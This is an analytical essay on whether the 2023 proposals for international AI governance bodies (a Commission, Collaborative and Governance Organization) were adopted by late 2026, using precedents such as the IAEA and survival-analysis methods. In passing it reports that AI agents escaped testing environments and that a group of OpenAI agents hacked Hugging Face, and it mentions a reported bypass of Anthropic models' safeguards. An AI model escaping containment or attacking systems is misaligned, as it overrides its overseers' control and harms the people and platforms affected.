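Because the work is divided among so many bodies, a scorer can either add up what they do or require a link between them. Adding is reasonable when the parts are useful without coordination. Suppose one organisation trained engineers in Kenya, a second gave them computing time and a third paid for access to a good model. The engineers could use all three services even if the organisations did not know about each other, so it would be unfair to deny credit just because the services were not offered under a single name.

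But the parts have to exist and reach the same people. Training in the Caribbean and computers in Central Asia would each help someone, but together they would not give anyone the full service. Two bodies that offer courses don't make up for the lack of one that supplies models. Several of the parts in the table are also still proposals, and a proposed fund and a proposed computing pool don't provide any computing. By December 2026 the parts together amounted to some capacity-building, some money for open tools and no known supply of frontier systems, which is at most a weak partial adoption.

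Even if separate programs provided every part of the Collaborative, together they still could not do one of its possible tasks. Ho and colleagues suggested offering membership and access to safe technology as a reward for countries that accepted stricter AI regulation or limits on military AI. Such an offer works only if somebody can withhold the reward. If one supplier insists on safety rules and another doesn't, a government that dislikes the rules can go to the second supplier. More suppliers would raise the score for access but make it harder to use access as an incentive.

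Separate organisations could create the link if a computing pool accepted only countries that met another body's safety standards, much as states refuse flights from places without ICAO certification. None of the six is known to have such a rule, and WAICO says any state may join.

Ho and colleagues also wanted entry conditions to prevent dangerous technology from spreading. They suggested excluding states likely to use AI for non-peaceful purposes, or requiring every member to join a governance regime first. An organisation that took this advice would have had to consider carefully whether to admit Russia, which invaded Ukraine in 2022 and is a founding member of WAICO. The lack of conditions does little harm while these bodies mostly offer courses and open tools. It would matter much more if one began distributing a system that could help people carry out cyberattacks or design weapons.

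Strict conditions that required good regulation first would exclude many of the people the Collaborative was meant to help, because poorer countries often lack the staff and institutions to regulate AI. Urvashi Aneja, who runs a research studio in India, told the July Dialogue that the lack of oversight capacity was one of the least-discussed AI divides. At Bridgetown, Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said that every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms. A Collaborative could meet both concerns by offering training and basic tools to everyone and applying strict conditions only to its most dangerous systems.

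Access as an incentive is an optional feature of the Collaborative, so its absence from WAICO does not lower the score under any of the five rules. A clear mandate for handling dangerous technology is essential, and WAICO's stated aim of promoting safe and secure AI is too general to count as one because it does not cover who may receive a powerful model or how members must protect it. Under the all-features rule, WAICO therefore does not count as a Collaborative even in part, and opening its Secretariat would not change that.

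## The Advanced AI Governance Organization and the problem of delay

By December 2026, no international body had the job of setting safety standards for advanced AI, helping governments apply them and checking compliance. Someone scoring the Advanced AI Governance Organization at the end of 2025 might well have marked it "failed". Nine months later, 22 political leaders asked UN members to explore creating a very similar institution. The leaders may not succeed, but a score of "failed" in 2025 would have been a guess about the future.

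Statisticians call this problem right-censoring, which occurs when researchers stop watching before the event they are studying has happened. If a medical trial ends after five years and a patient is still alive, her doctors know only that she lived for at least five years, and they would be wrong to record her death on the last day of the trial. Similarly, a proposal that nobody has adopted by the scoring date has an unknown outcome. Almost 41 months had passed since July 2023 by then, so adopting the Organization will take longer than that, if it happens at all. Unlike death, adoption may never happen, so people are tempted to treat a long wait as a rejection.

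### Standards, support and monitoring

Governments have made the most progress on standards. In October 2023 the G7 published a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop the most advanced AI systems. Its eleven actions include testing systems before release and reporting their limitations. The Hiroshima Process, which produced the code, was part of the July 2023 baseline, but the code earns some credit because it came later.

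The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, has written a treaty on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Ho and colleagues mentioned it as one of the lawmaking efforts under way in 2023. It opened for signature in September 2024, and the United States, the UK and the EU were among the first to sign. It takes effect only after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three Council of Europe members. That had not happened by the end of 2025, and whether the treaty enters into force by December 2026 is unconfirmed. A scorer should put the treaty at the charter stage and record its date of entry into force as unknown.

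The Organization's score does not depend much on that date, because the convention sets no technical limits for frontier models and so would be a weak substitute for the Organization's standards even if every signatory ratified it. The convention's duties are binding but general, whereas the G7 code is more specific but voluntary. Governments can also exempt national security from the convention, and they have some choice about how to apply it to private companies.

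There is less to report on implementation support. The network of national AI institutes has shared its evaluation methods, and the UN has encouraged training. But a testing standard is of little use to a government that has no one to run the tests. According to Mediafax's *Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi*, a UN official estimated in November 2026 that high-income countries had about 500 incident response teams and low-income countries had six.

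Monitoring exists only in its mildest form. In February 2025 the OECD launched a reporting framework for the G7 code. Companies answer a questionnaire about how they identify risks, secure their systems and handle incidents, and the OECD publishes the answers without checking whether they are true. About 20 organisations took part in the first round.

Self-reporting is the least demanding option in the 2023 paper. Under the Hiroshima framework, companies do the reporting, so the reports don't show whether a government has adopted good rules or enforces them.

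No international body inspects data centres or certifies that a model or a country's rules are safe. Private firms can certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, a December 2023 standard for how organisations manage AI, but this does not establish whether a particular model is dangerous. The EU comes closest to having an inspectorate. Its AI Act allows the European Commission to demand information about general-purpose models, evaluate them and fine their developers. These powers were due to begin in August 2026 and apply to any company that offers such models in the EU's 27 states, but other governments have no say in how the Commission uses them.

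National governments can act more forcefully than any international body. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* reports that the American government ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models because of a reported way around their safeguards. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models worldwide for 18 days. It was unclear how anyone could review the evidence behind the order.

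### The Norway–Finland call

Politicians began to discuss a stronger body again in September 2026, after AI agents had escaped from their testing environments that summer. In July, a large group of OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 21 September, Norwegian prime minister Jonas Gahr Støre and Finnish president Alexander Stubb launched a joint appeal, published in full in *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026).

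The leaders asked companies to accept mandatory testing before release and to give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They asked governments and regional organisations to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure every region has access to trusted evaluation. They asked UN members to build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution" that would set standards, "enable verification" and bring states together when AI systems cross certain capability thresholds.

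The appeal gives the institution two of the three tasks in the 2023 proposal, standards and verification. It leaves the third, help with implementation, to governments and regional organisations, and adds emergency meetings. The wording on verification is cautious, since an institution could "enable" it by agreeing on methods and leaving any inspections to others. According to Anews, Støre compared the institution to the IAEA, which suggests that he had something stronger in mind, but his co-signatories endorsed only the text of the appeal.

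Diario de Pernambuco's *Grupo de países quer criar um órgão de supervisão global da IA* (2026) counts 22 countries as supporters, but the supporters were 22 leaders from 20 states and the European Commission. Two were Finnish, and one was Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president. The states included Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa.

The United States, China, Britain and France were not among the September signatories (Hindustan Times, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, 2026), and neither was Italy. By the standard of the 2023 paper, that is a serious weakness. Ho and colleagues thought a small group might have to deal with urgent risks first, but they meant states at the frontier of AI or with relevant expertise. They also said it might be especially important for the rules to cover countries whose companies lead the field.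 Most of the September signatories would mainly oversee technology from other countries.

Stubb told Politico that some kind of safety barrier would be in the interest of the United States and China. He and his co-signatories did not ask anyone to slow AI development, which may have made the appeal easier to sign.

Matthias Spielkamp, who heads the Berlin civil rights group AlgorithmWatch, objected to the plan itself. He argued that a worldwide agreement would take years to negotiate while companies carried on as before, according to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*. He wanted the EU and the United States to enforce their existing laws, with heavy fines and prison sentences for executives. His argument is a reason to consider delay as well as the final outcome, because an institution is much less useful if it arrives after the harm it was meant to prevent.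 Governments could, however, enforce existing laws while negotiating a new agreement.

The appeal reached the endorsement stage, because national leaders publicly backed exploring an idea close to the Organization. It did not lead to an agency, defined thresholds or a testing regime.

### The Paris Call

France and Britain were absent in September but joined a different declaration seven weeks later. Governments and AI companies agreed it on 9 November at a meeting hosted by the French president, Emmanuel Macron. The official French publication is the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). The Government of the Netherlands published the same text as the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026).

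The signatories promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, supported by shared technical standards. They agreed to publish non-sensitive evaluation results in a standard format and to create a public repository that could hold testing methods and benchmarks. Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers, while developers agreed to disclose known risks and build ways to shut models down, including during training and internal use.

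The promises closest to monitoring are weaker. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing practices. They will follow strict safety standards, but national authorities will set or recognise those standards and oversee compliance. The signatories recognised the value of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help" with serious incidents. The declaration mentions the Norway–Finland call approvingly but does not repeat its request for an institution.

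Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) reports a complaint by the French safety group CeSIA that the Call lacked teeth. The Call contains no shared limits on risk, and Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) adds that the French government's communiqué gave no timetable and no sanctions. The criticism is fair if the Call is supposed to be a regulator, but the 2023 paper did not require sanctions. Common standards, with help in applying them, would provide much of what the paper proposed for the Organization. The lack of a deadline for finishing the common framework is more damaging than the lack of sanctions.

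Two days of reporting produced different lists of signatories. Stanciuc counts six governments and ten companies. The Dutch government lists nine of each. It adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the UK to Stanciuc's governments and omits one company, Sakana AI. By 23 November Macron claimed 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders, according to allAfrica (2026). The Call stayed open for signature, so some may have joined later. A scorer should give a count with its source and date, and should not infer from these numbers alone that support doubled in two weeks.

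Which companies signed matters more here than the total. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, which are among the leading American developers, signed the Call although the United States did not. Google, Meta and China did not sign.

Macron also suggested making agreement with the Call's principles a condition of market access. Ho and colleagues had similarly suggested that states restrict imports of AI from countries the Organization had not certified. Macron's idea is so far only a suggestion, but if a large market such as the EU adopted it, a voluntary standard could become hard for companies to ignore.

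The Paris Call endorses common standards and evaluations. It counts towards the Organization's first task, but it is not a charter for a new body.

### Bridgetown and Brussels

On 23 November the UN and Barbados held a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, where António Guterres announced a call for member states to "begin discussions" on a multilateral framework for managing AI risks. The framework would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, transparency requirements, independent oversight of advanced models and support for countries that need help implementing these measures. That list covers all three of the Organization's tasks more clearly than either the Paris Call or the institution proposed in the Norway–Finland call.

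But a framework is not an institution, and the summit's organisers wanted common principles that governments could adapt to their national systems, not a treaty or binding rules. The deadline is also less firm than some headlines suggested. Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* reports that Guterres asked states to develop the framework "within the next year". He described the Bridgetown call as a call only for talks to begin. He leaves office at the end of December 2026, so his successor will have to decide how hard to press for the deadline.

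Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, went further than her co-host. She agreed that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to a frontier company's models in an emergency, and said this had to be a condition of the sale. A small country would find that hard to negotiate alone, which is a practical argument for an organisation that could set the same condition for everyone.

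The summit counts as an endorsement of talks on a framework because Mottley speaks for the government of Barbados. Guterres does not speak for a government, but Barbados alone is enough for that stage. This is a limitation of the scale, which places a single small state at the same stage as a coalition of 20.

Ministers in Brussels added to the pressure on 1 December. Hungary's technology minister, Zoltán Tanács, said the EU should speak with one voice and start work on an international agreement, according to UA.News' *EU ministers call for global AI safety pact*. His government had also proposed placing outside evaluators in AI laboratories. *Tanács Zoltán* (Bede, 2026) describes a plan for a team of European experts with the power to slow or stop risky development. That would be stronger than anything in the September or November texts, but it was one government's proposal, which the EU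 had not adopted.

The next scheduled meetings were an informal session of the UN General Assembly on 15 December 2026 and the second Global Dialogue on AI Governance in May 2027. The session was partly meant to build support for the Dialogue. Neither meeting can create an organisation by itself, but a group of states could use them to start drafting one.

### Washington and Beijing

On 23 September the UN Security Council held its first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). His statement comes close to rejecting the Organization in principle.

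The American government still accepts some kinds of cooperation, however. Its treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the Paris discussions, and in late September it announced a dialogue with China that includes a channel for AI incidents. That channel would help the two governments in a crisis, but it would set no standards for anyone else. At home, the American government has relied on voluntary commitments from AI companies.

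China supports global governance in general but has backed its own design. It signed neither the Norway–Finland call nor the Paris Call. President Xi Jinping called for a "just and equitable" system in July 2026, the day after WAICO's founders signed their agreement. The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China's AI club* notes that no G7 country joined, and argues that the organisation can shape how the world uses AI without formal authority.

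WAICO's planned functions include harmonising technical standards, so it might one day do part of the Governance Organization's work. It could also make that work harder if one group of states followed standards written in Shanghai and another followed standards written in Paris or Brussels. But Kazakhstan, which Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists among WAICO's founders, also backed the September call, as did Kenya and South Africa. These governments evidently did not see the two plans as alternatives.

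Without the United States and China, other countries could still found an Organization and write standards for it, but they would have trouble monitoring the companies that matter most. The September leaders are therefore more likely to get a body that sets standards than one that inspects companies, unless access to their markets gives them enough leverage.

### One proposal at four dates

The Organization's record looks quite different depending on when someone stops the clock.

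| Scoring date | Standards and support | Monitoring | Plans for a new body |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | Voluntary G7 code | None | Under discussion |
| End of 2024 | Also a human rights convention, open for signature, and joint tests by national institutes | None | UN advisers do not recommend an agency |
| End of 2025 | Much the same | Companies report on themselves | China has proposed WAICO |
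| December 2026 | Also the Paris promise of a common framework | Self-reporting, with stronger powers in the EU | Leaders from 20 states ask UN members to explore an institution; WAICO has a founding agreement |

At the end of 2023, Siegele wrote in *A global agency to oversee AI is a tall order*, a preview of 2024 for The Economist, that the world's governments were expected to decide over the coming year what kind of global body they wanted. They made no such decision. In September 2024 the UN's advisory body considered an AI agency with monitoring and enforcement powers and did not recommend one, although it said that more serious risks might make one necessary. Because Siegele's forecast had a date, a scorer could fairly mark it wrong at the end of 2024, but the same events could not show whether the 2023 proposal had failed, since it set no deadline.

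The cut-off matters much more under some scoring rules than others. If international work of any kind counts, the Organization had earned partial credit by the end of 2023 and still had it three years later, with slightly more work to support it. If only a new international body with the core mandate counts, the score was "none" on the first three dates and still "none" in December 2026, or a weak "partial" for a scorer who accepts WAICO's role in harmonising standards. Neither rule gives credit for the September call, because it has not yet produced an institution. The proposal's stage changed a great deal in 2026 but its score barely moved, so a record should include both.

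Public attention is a poor guide to either. By the UN's count, 128 of the 194 statements in the General Assembly's 2026 debate mentioned AI, up from five in 2022, but a delegate can mention AI in order to oppose an agency.

### How long earlier bodies took

The IAEA, the precedent politicians cite most often, was founded quite quickly. President Dwight Eisenhower proposed an international atomic energy agency in a speech to the UN on 8 December 1953. A small group of states began drafting a statute, and the Soviet Union later joined the talks. The statute took effect on 29 July 1957, 1,329 days (just under three years and eight months) after the speech.

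DeepMind published its summary of the 2023 paper on 11 July of that year. The IAEA took 1,329 days to establish, and the same period counted from that date ends on 1 March 2027. At the beginning of December 2026, the Organization therefore had about three months left to match the IAEA. To do so, it would need a founding text in force two months before the next Global Dialogue meets, which is very unlikely.

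This comparison sets a harsh standard for the 2023 paper, however, because Eisenhower led one of the two nuclear superpowers, while Ho and his co-authors were researchers and ended their paper without a recommendation. The September 2026 appeal is closer to Eisenhower's speech, though none of its signatories leads a comparable AI power. Counting the same 1,329 days from 21 September 2026 instead of from the 2023 paper makes the expected date more than three years later, 12 May 2030.

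The length of the delay also depends on the endpoint chosen. The IAEA adopted its first system of safeguards in 1961, and its comprehensive inspections began in the years after the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970. If the endpoint is monitoring, the delay is at least seven years. ICAO dates from 1944, and its council adopted the first international Rules of the Air in 1948. Siegele says ICAO spent decades talking before it regulated air traffic. That seems too long, but even four years is a substantial wait for a standard from a new body.

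An international trade organization took much longer to establish. In March 1948 more than 50 countries signed a charter in Havana for an International Trade Organization. The US Congress never approved it, and in 1950 the Truman administration stopped seeking its approval. Governments instead used the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, a provisional arrangement with a small secretariat, until the World Trade Organization (WTO) opened in January 1995.

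| Proposal | Outcome | Time taken | Same time counted from July 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eisenhower's atomic agency, December 1953 | IAEA statute in force, July 1957 | Under 3 years 8 months | March 2027 |
| International Trade Organization, March 1948 | WTO opens, January 1995 | 46 years 9 months | April 2070 |
| Baruch Plan's atomic authority, June 1946 | Never created | More than 80 years so far | No date |

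A scorer in 1951 could correctly have marked the International Trade Organization as not adopted, but would have been wrong to conclude that the world would never have a trade organisation. It is debatable whether the WTO is a late version of the same proposal. The WTO has a stronger system for settling disputes and covers services and intellectual property, but it lacks the earlier charter's chapters on employment and commodity agreements. A longer delay makes it harder to claim that governments adopted the original proposal.

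The Baruch Plan shows that an institution's score can depend on which proposal it is compared with. In June 1946 the United States proposed an international authority that would own or control the most dangerous nuclear activities, with no veto to protect states that broke the rules. The Soviet Union opposed the plan, and it failed in the Security Council. Eleven years later the IAEA took on a small part of the work. It was a fast and fairly complete success for Eisenhower's idea, but at most a late and partial one for Baruch's. The same could happen in AI governance if states rejected an inspectorate and then created a modest standard-setting body. The Organization would then score well on the 2023 checklist, where monitoring is optional, while OpenAI's plan of May 2023 would score badly.

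### The proposals that nobody remembers

People who discuss a world body for AI usually compare it with the IAEA, ICAO or CERN. This creates selection bias, because all three were actually set up. Someone who studied only these bodies would conclude that international institutions take a few years to set up, but that estimate leaves out proposals that took longer or were never adopted. Failed proposals are easy to overlook because they have no headquarters or official history, and few people cite them.

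A UN expert raised the issue of autonomous weapons at the Human Rights Council in 2013, and governments have discussed it since without agreeing a binding treaty. In an interview with Goldberg in *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN*, Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation discusses a recent setback in those negotiations. She also notes a common criticism of the UN, that it can act only after enough of its members agree. After 13 years this case is still censored, meaning that the final delay is not yet known. Any estimate of how long AI agreements take should include it, because counting only completed agreements would make the delay look too short.

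Medical researchers have a standard way to include such cases, the Kaplan–Meier method. Suppose a historian tracks ten proposals for international bodies. Governments adopt two of them in the second year, which leaves eight. Three of the eight are so recent that she can follow them only to the end of the third year. Governments adopt one of the remaining five in the fourth year.

She first works out the chance that a proposal goes unadopted in each period, which is 8/10 in the second year and 4/5 in the fourth. The chance that it is still unadopted after four years is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, so the estimated chance of adoption within four years is 36%. Counting the three recent proposals as failures would have given 3 out of 10, or 30%, and dropping them would have given 3 out of 7, or 43%. Looking only at the three successes would have made adoption look certain, with an average wait of less than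 three years.

The method assumes that the recent proposals have about the same prospects as the older ones, which may be false for AI. The technology is changing faster than aviation or nuclear power did, and incidents such as the Hugging Face attack can suddenly make governments more willing to act. But the two leading powers of the 1950s agreed to found the IAEA, and today's two have not agreed on anything similar for AI. The IAEA's founding in 1957 therefore shows what is possible with superpower support but is weak evidence of what is likely. Nobody has a complete list of failed proposals, so the Organization's chances can't be reliably stated as a precise percentage.

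### A deadline set in advance

The obvious objection to waiting is that if "not adopted" always means "not yet", no proposal can ever fail. Supporters of the Organization could still cite the WTO in 2069 as a precedent for late adoption. Under this rule, successes are recorded whenever they happen but failures never are, so waiting can only improve the score.

Scorers can handle delay by choosing a date before the outcome is known and reporting whether the institution was adopted by then. "Nobody had founded an Advanced AI Governance Organization by July 2033" would be a definite result. If governments founded one in 2035, that statement would still be true, so the scorer would keep it and add a second entry for the late adoption.

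Ten years is a reasonable horizon for this proposal. If states matched the IAEA's pace from the September appeal, they would found a body by May 2030, three years before the horizon ends, which leaves the body some time to start work. Ten years is also short enough for today's scorers to see whether they were right. The March 2027 date would be too strict, because it holds a research paper to the pace set by a presidential speech, while the trade precedent would postpone any verdict until 2070.

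Someone who expects AI to become much more dangerous within two or three years could defend an earlier deadline by arguing that a body founded in 2033 would come too late to do its job. Whether the body arrives in time is a separate question from whether governments adopt the proposal at all, and the two can have different deadlines. A scorer cannot choose a short deadline after a disappointing summit or extend it after a promising one.

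Some events might justify a final score before the horizon. If every major AI power formally rejected an international standard-setter, as the Truman administration in effect abandoned the trade charter, a scorer could record a rejection with its date. Governments could also meet the need in another way, for example if the EU's rules became the world standard through trade. Statisticians would call that a competing event, because it would make the original outcome less likely without rejecting it. Neither had happened by December 2026. American opposition is close to a rejection by one essential government, but the next administration could take a different position from Kratsios's well before 2033.

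## Whether the 2023 proposals caused the bodies that followed

The UN Panel does most of what Ho and colleagues wanted from a Commission on Frontier AI, but this does not show that their paper influenced its creation. Governments had been trying to set up an international panel on AI since 2018, and the UN's negotiators could have designed this one without reading the 2023 paper. A matching body is enough for adoption, but uptake also requires that the proposal helped to create that body.

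Adoption is enough for a reader who only wants to know whether the world has a scientific panel on AI. But anyone deciding whether to spend a year writing a similar proposal also needs to know about uptake, because a paper has no effect if it describes what governments were about to do anyway.

### How to test a claim of influence

Political scientists investigate such claims by process tracing. They follow a decision through its drafts, meetings and correspondence, and ask at each step what they should find if the claim were true. One test they use is the hoop test, named by Stephen Van Evera in 1997, which a true claim has to pass. If the 2023 paper influenced the UN Panel, the people who designed the Panel must have been able to know about the paper before they settled the design. The claim is false if they couldn't have known about it, but showing that they could is only weak evidence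 of influence, because they could have known about hundreds of papers.

A smoking-gun test looks for evidence that would be hard to explain any other way, such as a drafter citing the paper as a source or copying a feature that nobody else had suggested. Such evidence nearly proves the causal claim, but its absence is weaker evidence against it, because officials often use ideas without recording where they came from.

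A citation is much stronger evidence of influence than a feature that most such bodies share, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a scorer thinks there is a 30% chance that a paper influenced a new body. She estimates that founders would cite the paper in 30% of cases where it had influenced them and in 1% of cases where it had not. If she finds a citation, her estimate rises under Bayes' rule to (0.3 × 0.3) ÷ (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.01), or about 93%. If she finds none, it falls only to about 23%. Now suppose the shared feature is an annual report, which 90% of influenced bodies and 80% of the others publish. Finding one would raise her estimate from 30% to about 33%.

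*Towards a UN Role in Governing Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models*, a United Nations University working paper (Hausenloy and Dennis, 2023), contains a small example of a distinctive copied feature. It credits Lewis Ho with proposing an "Advanced AI Governance Agency". That label appears only in the summary table of Ho's 2023 paper, so the table is the likely source. A reader could have guessed where the name came from even without the credit to Ho.

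### What the UN's advisers could have known

The UN Panel grew out of a September 2024 recommendation for a scientific panel by the Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI. The 2023 paper did not inspire the advisory body, which the Secretary-General's office had first proposed in 2020. But the body's members began work in late October 2023, more than three months after the paper appeared, so they could have used it.

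They also had several ways to hear about it. Hausenloy and Dennis published their working paper in September 2023, partly to frame the advisory body's agenda. Nabil's essay *Global AI Governance and the United Nations* presents all four of the 2023 models and calls the paper that proposed them a valuable starting point. He based the essay on a letter he sent to Amandeep Gill, the UN's technology envoy, before the advisory body's first meeting. The essay cites an article from November 2023, so he finished it after that meeting, and only the letter could have reached Gill beforehand. If the letter described the four models, Gill had a summary of them before the advisory body met.

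The United Nations' *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI* gives the membership as 39 people from 33 countries. None of the paper's eleven authors was a member, but senior people from two of their employers were. James Manyika of Google co-chaired the body, and Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, was a member. The claim that the advisers could have known about the paper therefore passes the hoop test easily.

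Members of the advisory body could have known about the 2023 paper without favouring its proposals. Hausenloy and Dennis thought it premature to launch an international organisation for AI, and wanted the UN to build norms and consensus instead of acting as a technical regulator. Nabil also opposed a global agency, and argued that a research centre like CERN would work better as a project of technologically advanced countries than under the UN. The advisory body went on to recommend a panel and a policy dialogue but not an agency, much as these writers had advised. If its members learned of the 2023 paper through these writers, they also received arguments against half of the institutions it proposed.

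### Looking for a citation or a copied feature

The interim report that the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI published in December 2023 has one feature in common with the 2023 paper by Ho and colleagues, a list of functions for international governance. According to the press release, *UN AI Advisory Body calls for grounding artificial intelligence in universal principles* (2023), the report's central proposal was its list of seven functions. Ho and colleagues listed eight, which they then grouped into institutions.

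This is weak evidence of borrowing, because deciding what work needs doing before choosing an organisation is an obvious way to begin. The contents also differ, since Ho and colleagues included a function for controlling data and computing power, whereas the UN's advisers emphasised sharing them with countries that had too little.

*Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the final report of the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, is a better test because it explains where the idea of a panel came from. The section proposing the panel lists four precedents: the IPCC, the Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES), the UN's committee on atomic radiation and the Scientific Committee on Antarctic Research. Ho and colleagues also used the IPCC and IPBES, but their third model was the panel that assesses damage to the ozone layer under the Montreal Protocol,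 which the advisers did not include. In the same section, the advisers cited the interim Safety Report but not the 2023 paper.

A citation elsewhere in the final report would add little evidence that the paper shaped the panel. It would only confirm that the writers knew about the paper, which is already likely.

The more distinctive parts of the Commission are also missing. Ho and colleagues suggested it might write a "Conceptual Framework", as IPBES had done, to give researchers from different fields a common language. They wanted it to concentrate on the most advanced systems, whereas the advisers wanted a broad panel that would also study how AI could help with health care, farming and education.

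The advisers' own body was a much closer model for the panel's membership than the 2023 paper, which gives no size or method of selection. The advisers suggested 30 to 50 experts, nominated in a way "comparable to how the Advisory Body was established". The UN Panel's size and open call closely resemble the advisory body's.

The closest match in the final report is to another institution proposed in 2023, the Frontier AI Collaborative. The advisers proposed a global fund for AI and suggested that it learn from Gavi and the Global Fund, the two public health bodies that Ho and colleagues cite for the Collaborative. Two shared precedents are stronger evidence of influence than one, but these are probably the best-known examples of pooled international money for poorer countries, so the advisers could easily have chosen them independently. The fund also remains a proposal, so even if the advisers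 did take the idea from the 2023 paper, this would count as influence but not yet as uptake.

The next step, from the advisory body to the Panel, is better documented. The OECD's *UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence (HLAB-AI)* describes the advisory body's recommendations as "inspiration" for the Global Digital Compact, in which governments committed to the Panel. But governments had already negotiated the Compact for months when they adopted it, in the same month that the final report came out, so most of the inspiration must have come from the interim report and the advisers' consultations.

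A draft timeline in *Governing AI for Humanity*, a set of slides by the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, lists more than 50 consultations with over 2,000 people and organisations. Many of them probably suggested something like the IPCC, which makes it harder to credit any one source.

### Bengio and the other personal links

Yoshua Bengio's part in the 2023 paper, the Safety Report and the UN Panel is the strongest reason to suspect that the paper had some effect.

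The order of events weakens the link to the UN Panel. The General Assembly set the Panel's mandate in August 2025 and appointed its members in February 2026, so Bengio's role as co-chair cannot explain the mandate. He may still influence how the Panel works, for instance by encouraging it to use the Safety Report.

The link to the Safety Report is more plausible. In September 2023, two months after the paper and two months before the Bletchley summit, the British government put Bengio on the advisory board of its Frontier AI Taskforce. He could therefore have recommended a scientific assessment before the government commissioned one. But when Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced the plan a week before the summit, he named the IPCC as the inspiration. Bengio's scientific reputation would also explain why the government chose him to lead the work, even if he had never written about institutions.

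Robert Trager of Oxford is another link, since he co-wrote both the 2023 paper and the 2024 study by Pouget and colleagues. He also directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, which published its own design for the UN Panel. The General Assembly left out several parts of that design, so the evidence that his group tried to influence the negotiators is stronger than the evidence that it succeeded.

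In a field this small, it is easy to find a personal link between almost any proposal and any body. In October 2023 a group that included Mustafa Suleyman, Eric Schmidt and Ian Bremmer proposed an International Panel on AI Safety modelled on the IPCC. Bremmer was also a member of the UN's advisory body and helped to write the UN recommendation, which is a closer link to the UN Panel than any of the paper's authors had. If a personal link were enough to prove uptake, both proposals would deserve credit for the UN Panel, and Bremmer's would deserve more.

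### The panel that governments tried to build first

The main rival explanation is that the UN Panel came from an older idea. Ho and colleagues cite "several recent proposals" for a body like their Commission, including a 2018 article by Nicolas Miailhe (spelled "Mailhe" in their references), *Why We Need an Intergovernmental Panel for Artificial Intelligence*. The United Nations University published the article, so the idea was circulating in the UN system five years before the 2023 paper.

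Hausenloy and Dennis show where UN researchers at the time thought these proposals came from. They credit Ho and colleagues with the agency, the safety project and the collaborative. For a panel like the IPCC, they cite Miailhe's article, a blueprint in *Nature* and advice that research groups at Oxford and Cambridge had sent to a UN panel on digital cooperation, which reported in 2019. Their document therefore shows that the 2023 paper reached the UN, but it traces the scientific panel to other people.

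France and Canada had already tried to put the idea into practice. In March 2018 Emmanuel Macron called for an "IPCC" for artificial intelligence. That December the two governments announced an International Panel on AI to bring together experts from research, industry, civil society and government. They wanted it to become a global reference point for research on AI and its effects.

The American government objected that the panel would be too bureaucratic and might slow AI development. France and Canada renamed the plan the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) in 2019, while they sought support from the rest of the G7. The United States joined in May 2020. Michael Kratsios, then the US chief technology officer, said democracies needed shared principles to counter China's use of AI. By 2026 he was arguing against global governance of AI.

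GPAI opened in June 2020 with 15 members, including the European Union. The OECD hosted its secretariat, and centres in Montreal and Paris supported its experts. The experts worked in groups on responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation and commercialisation. They wrote reports and ran practical projects, but GPAI did not regularly assess the whole field the way the IPCC does for climate science. In July 2024 its members agreed to combine it with the OECD's work on AI. The new partnership had 44 countries and kept the GPAI name.

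The International Panel on AI was renamed GPAI, its work became narrower, and it then lost most of its independence. In 2021, a scorer looking for the original name would have found nothing, while one who counted GPAI as a renamed body would have given partial credit, because its experts did study AI for governments. By September 2024, the UN's advisers saw GPAI partly as a source of training and suggested that its centres might support their capacity development network. They still thought the world needed a scientific panel, which suggests that GPAI had not met that need.

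Given this history, the UN would probably have considered a scientific panel even without the 2023 paper. Two G7 governments had wanted one for years, and diplomats already knew the IPCC as a model. But the older idea does not explain the timing. Governments weakened the panel in 2019, then agreed in 2024 to create one for all 193 UN members. The most obvious reasons for the change are the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and the many warnings and proposals that followed. The 2023 paper was one of those proposals and may have helped a little to make the old idea respectable again, but any influence it had is almost impossible to separate from that of the others.

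### The taskforce that came before the paper

Ho and colleagues' paper did not lead to Britain's Foundation Model Taskforce, which the government announced in April 2023, before the paper appeared. Some influence ran the other way. Ian Hogarth, who became the taskforce's chair in June, had published an article in April suggesting that a highly secure international facility should build advanced AI, and Ho and colleagues cite the article as a forerunner of the Collaborative.

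Publication dates can mislead, however, because ideas can circulate before a paper appears. In their acknowledgements, Ho and colleagues thank seminar participants who discussed early versions of the work in September 2022 and June 2023. The first seminar took place seven months before the government announced the taskforce, so someone there could in principle have carried the ideas to British officials. Without evidence that anyone did, this possibility justifies further research but not credit. Any such credit would also belong to the early ideas, since nobody outside the researchers' circle could yet have read the paper.

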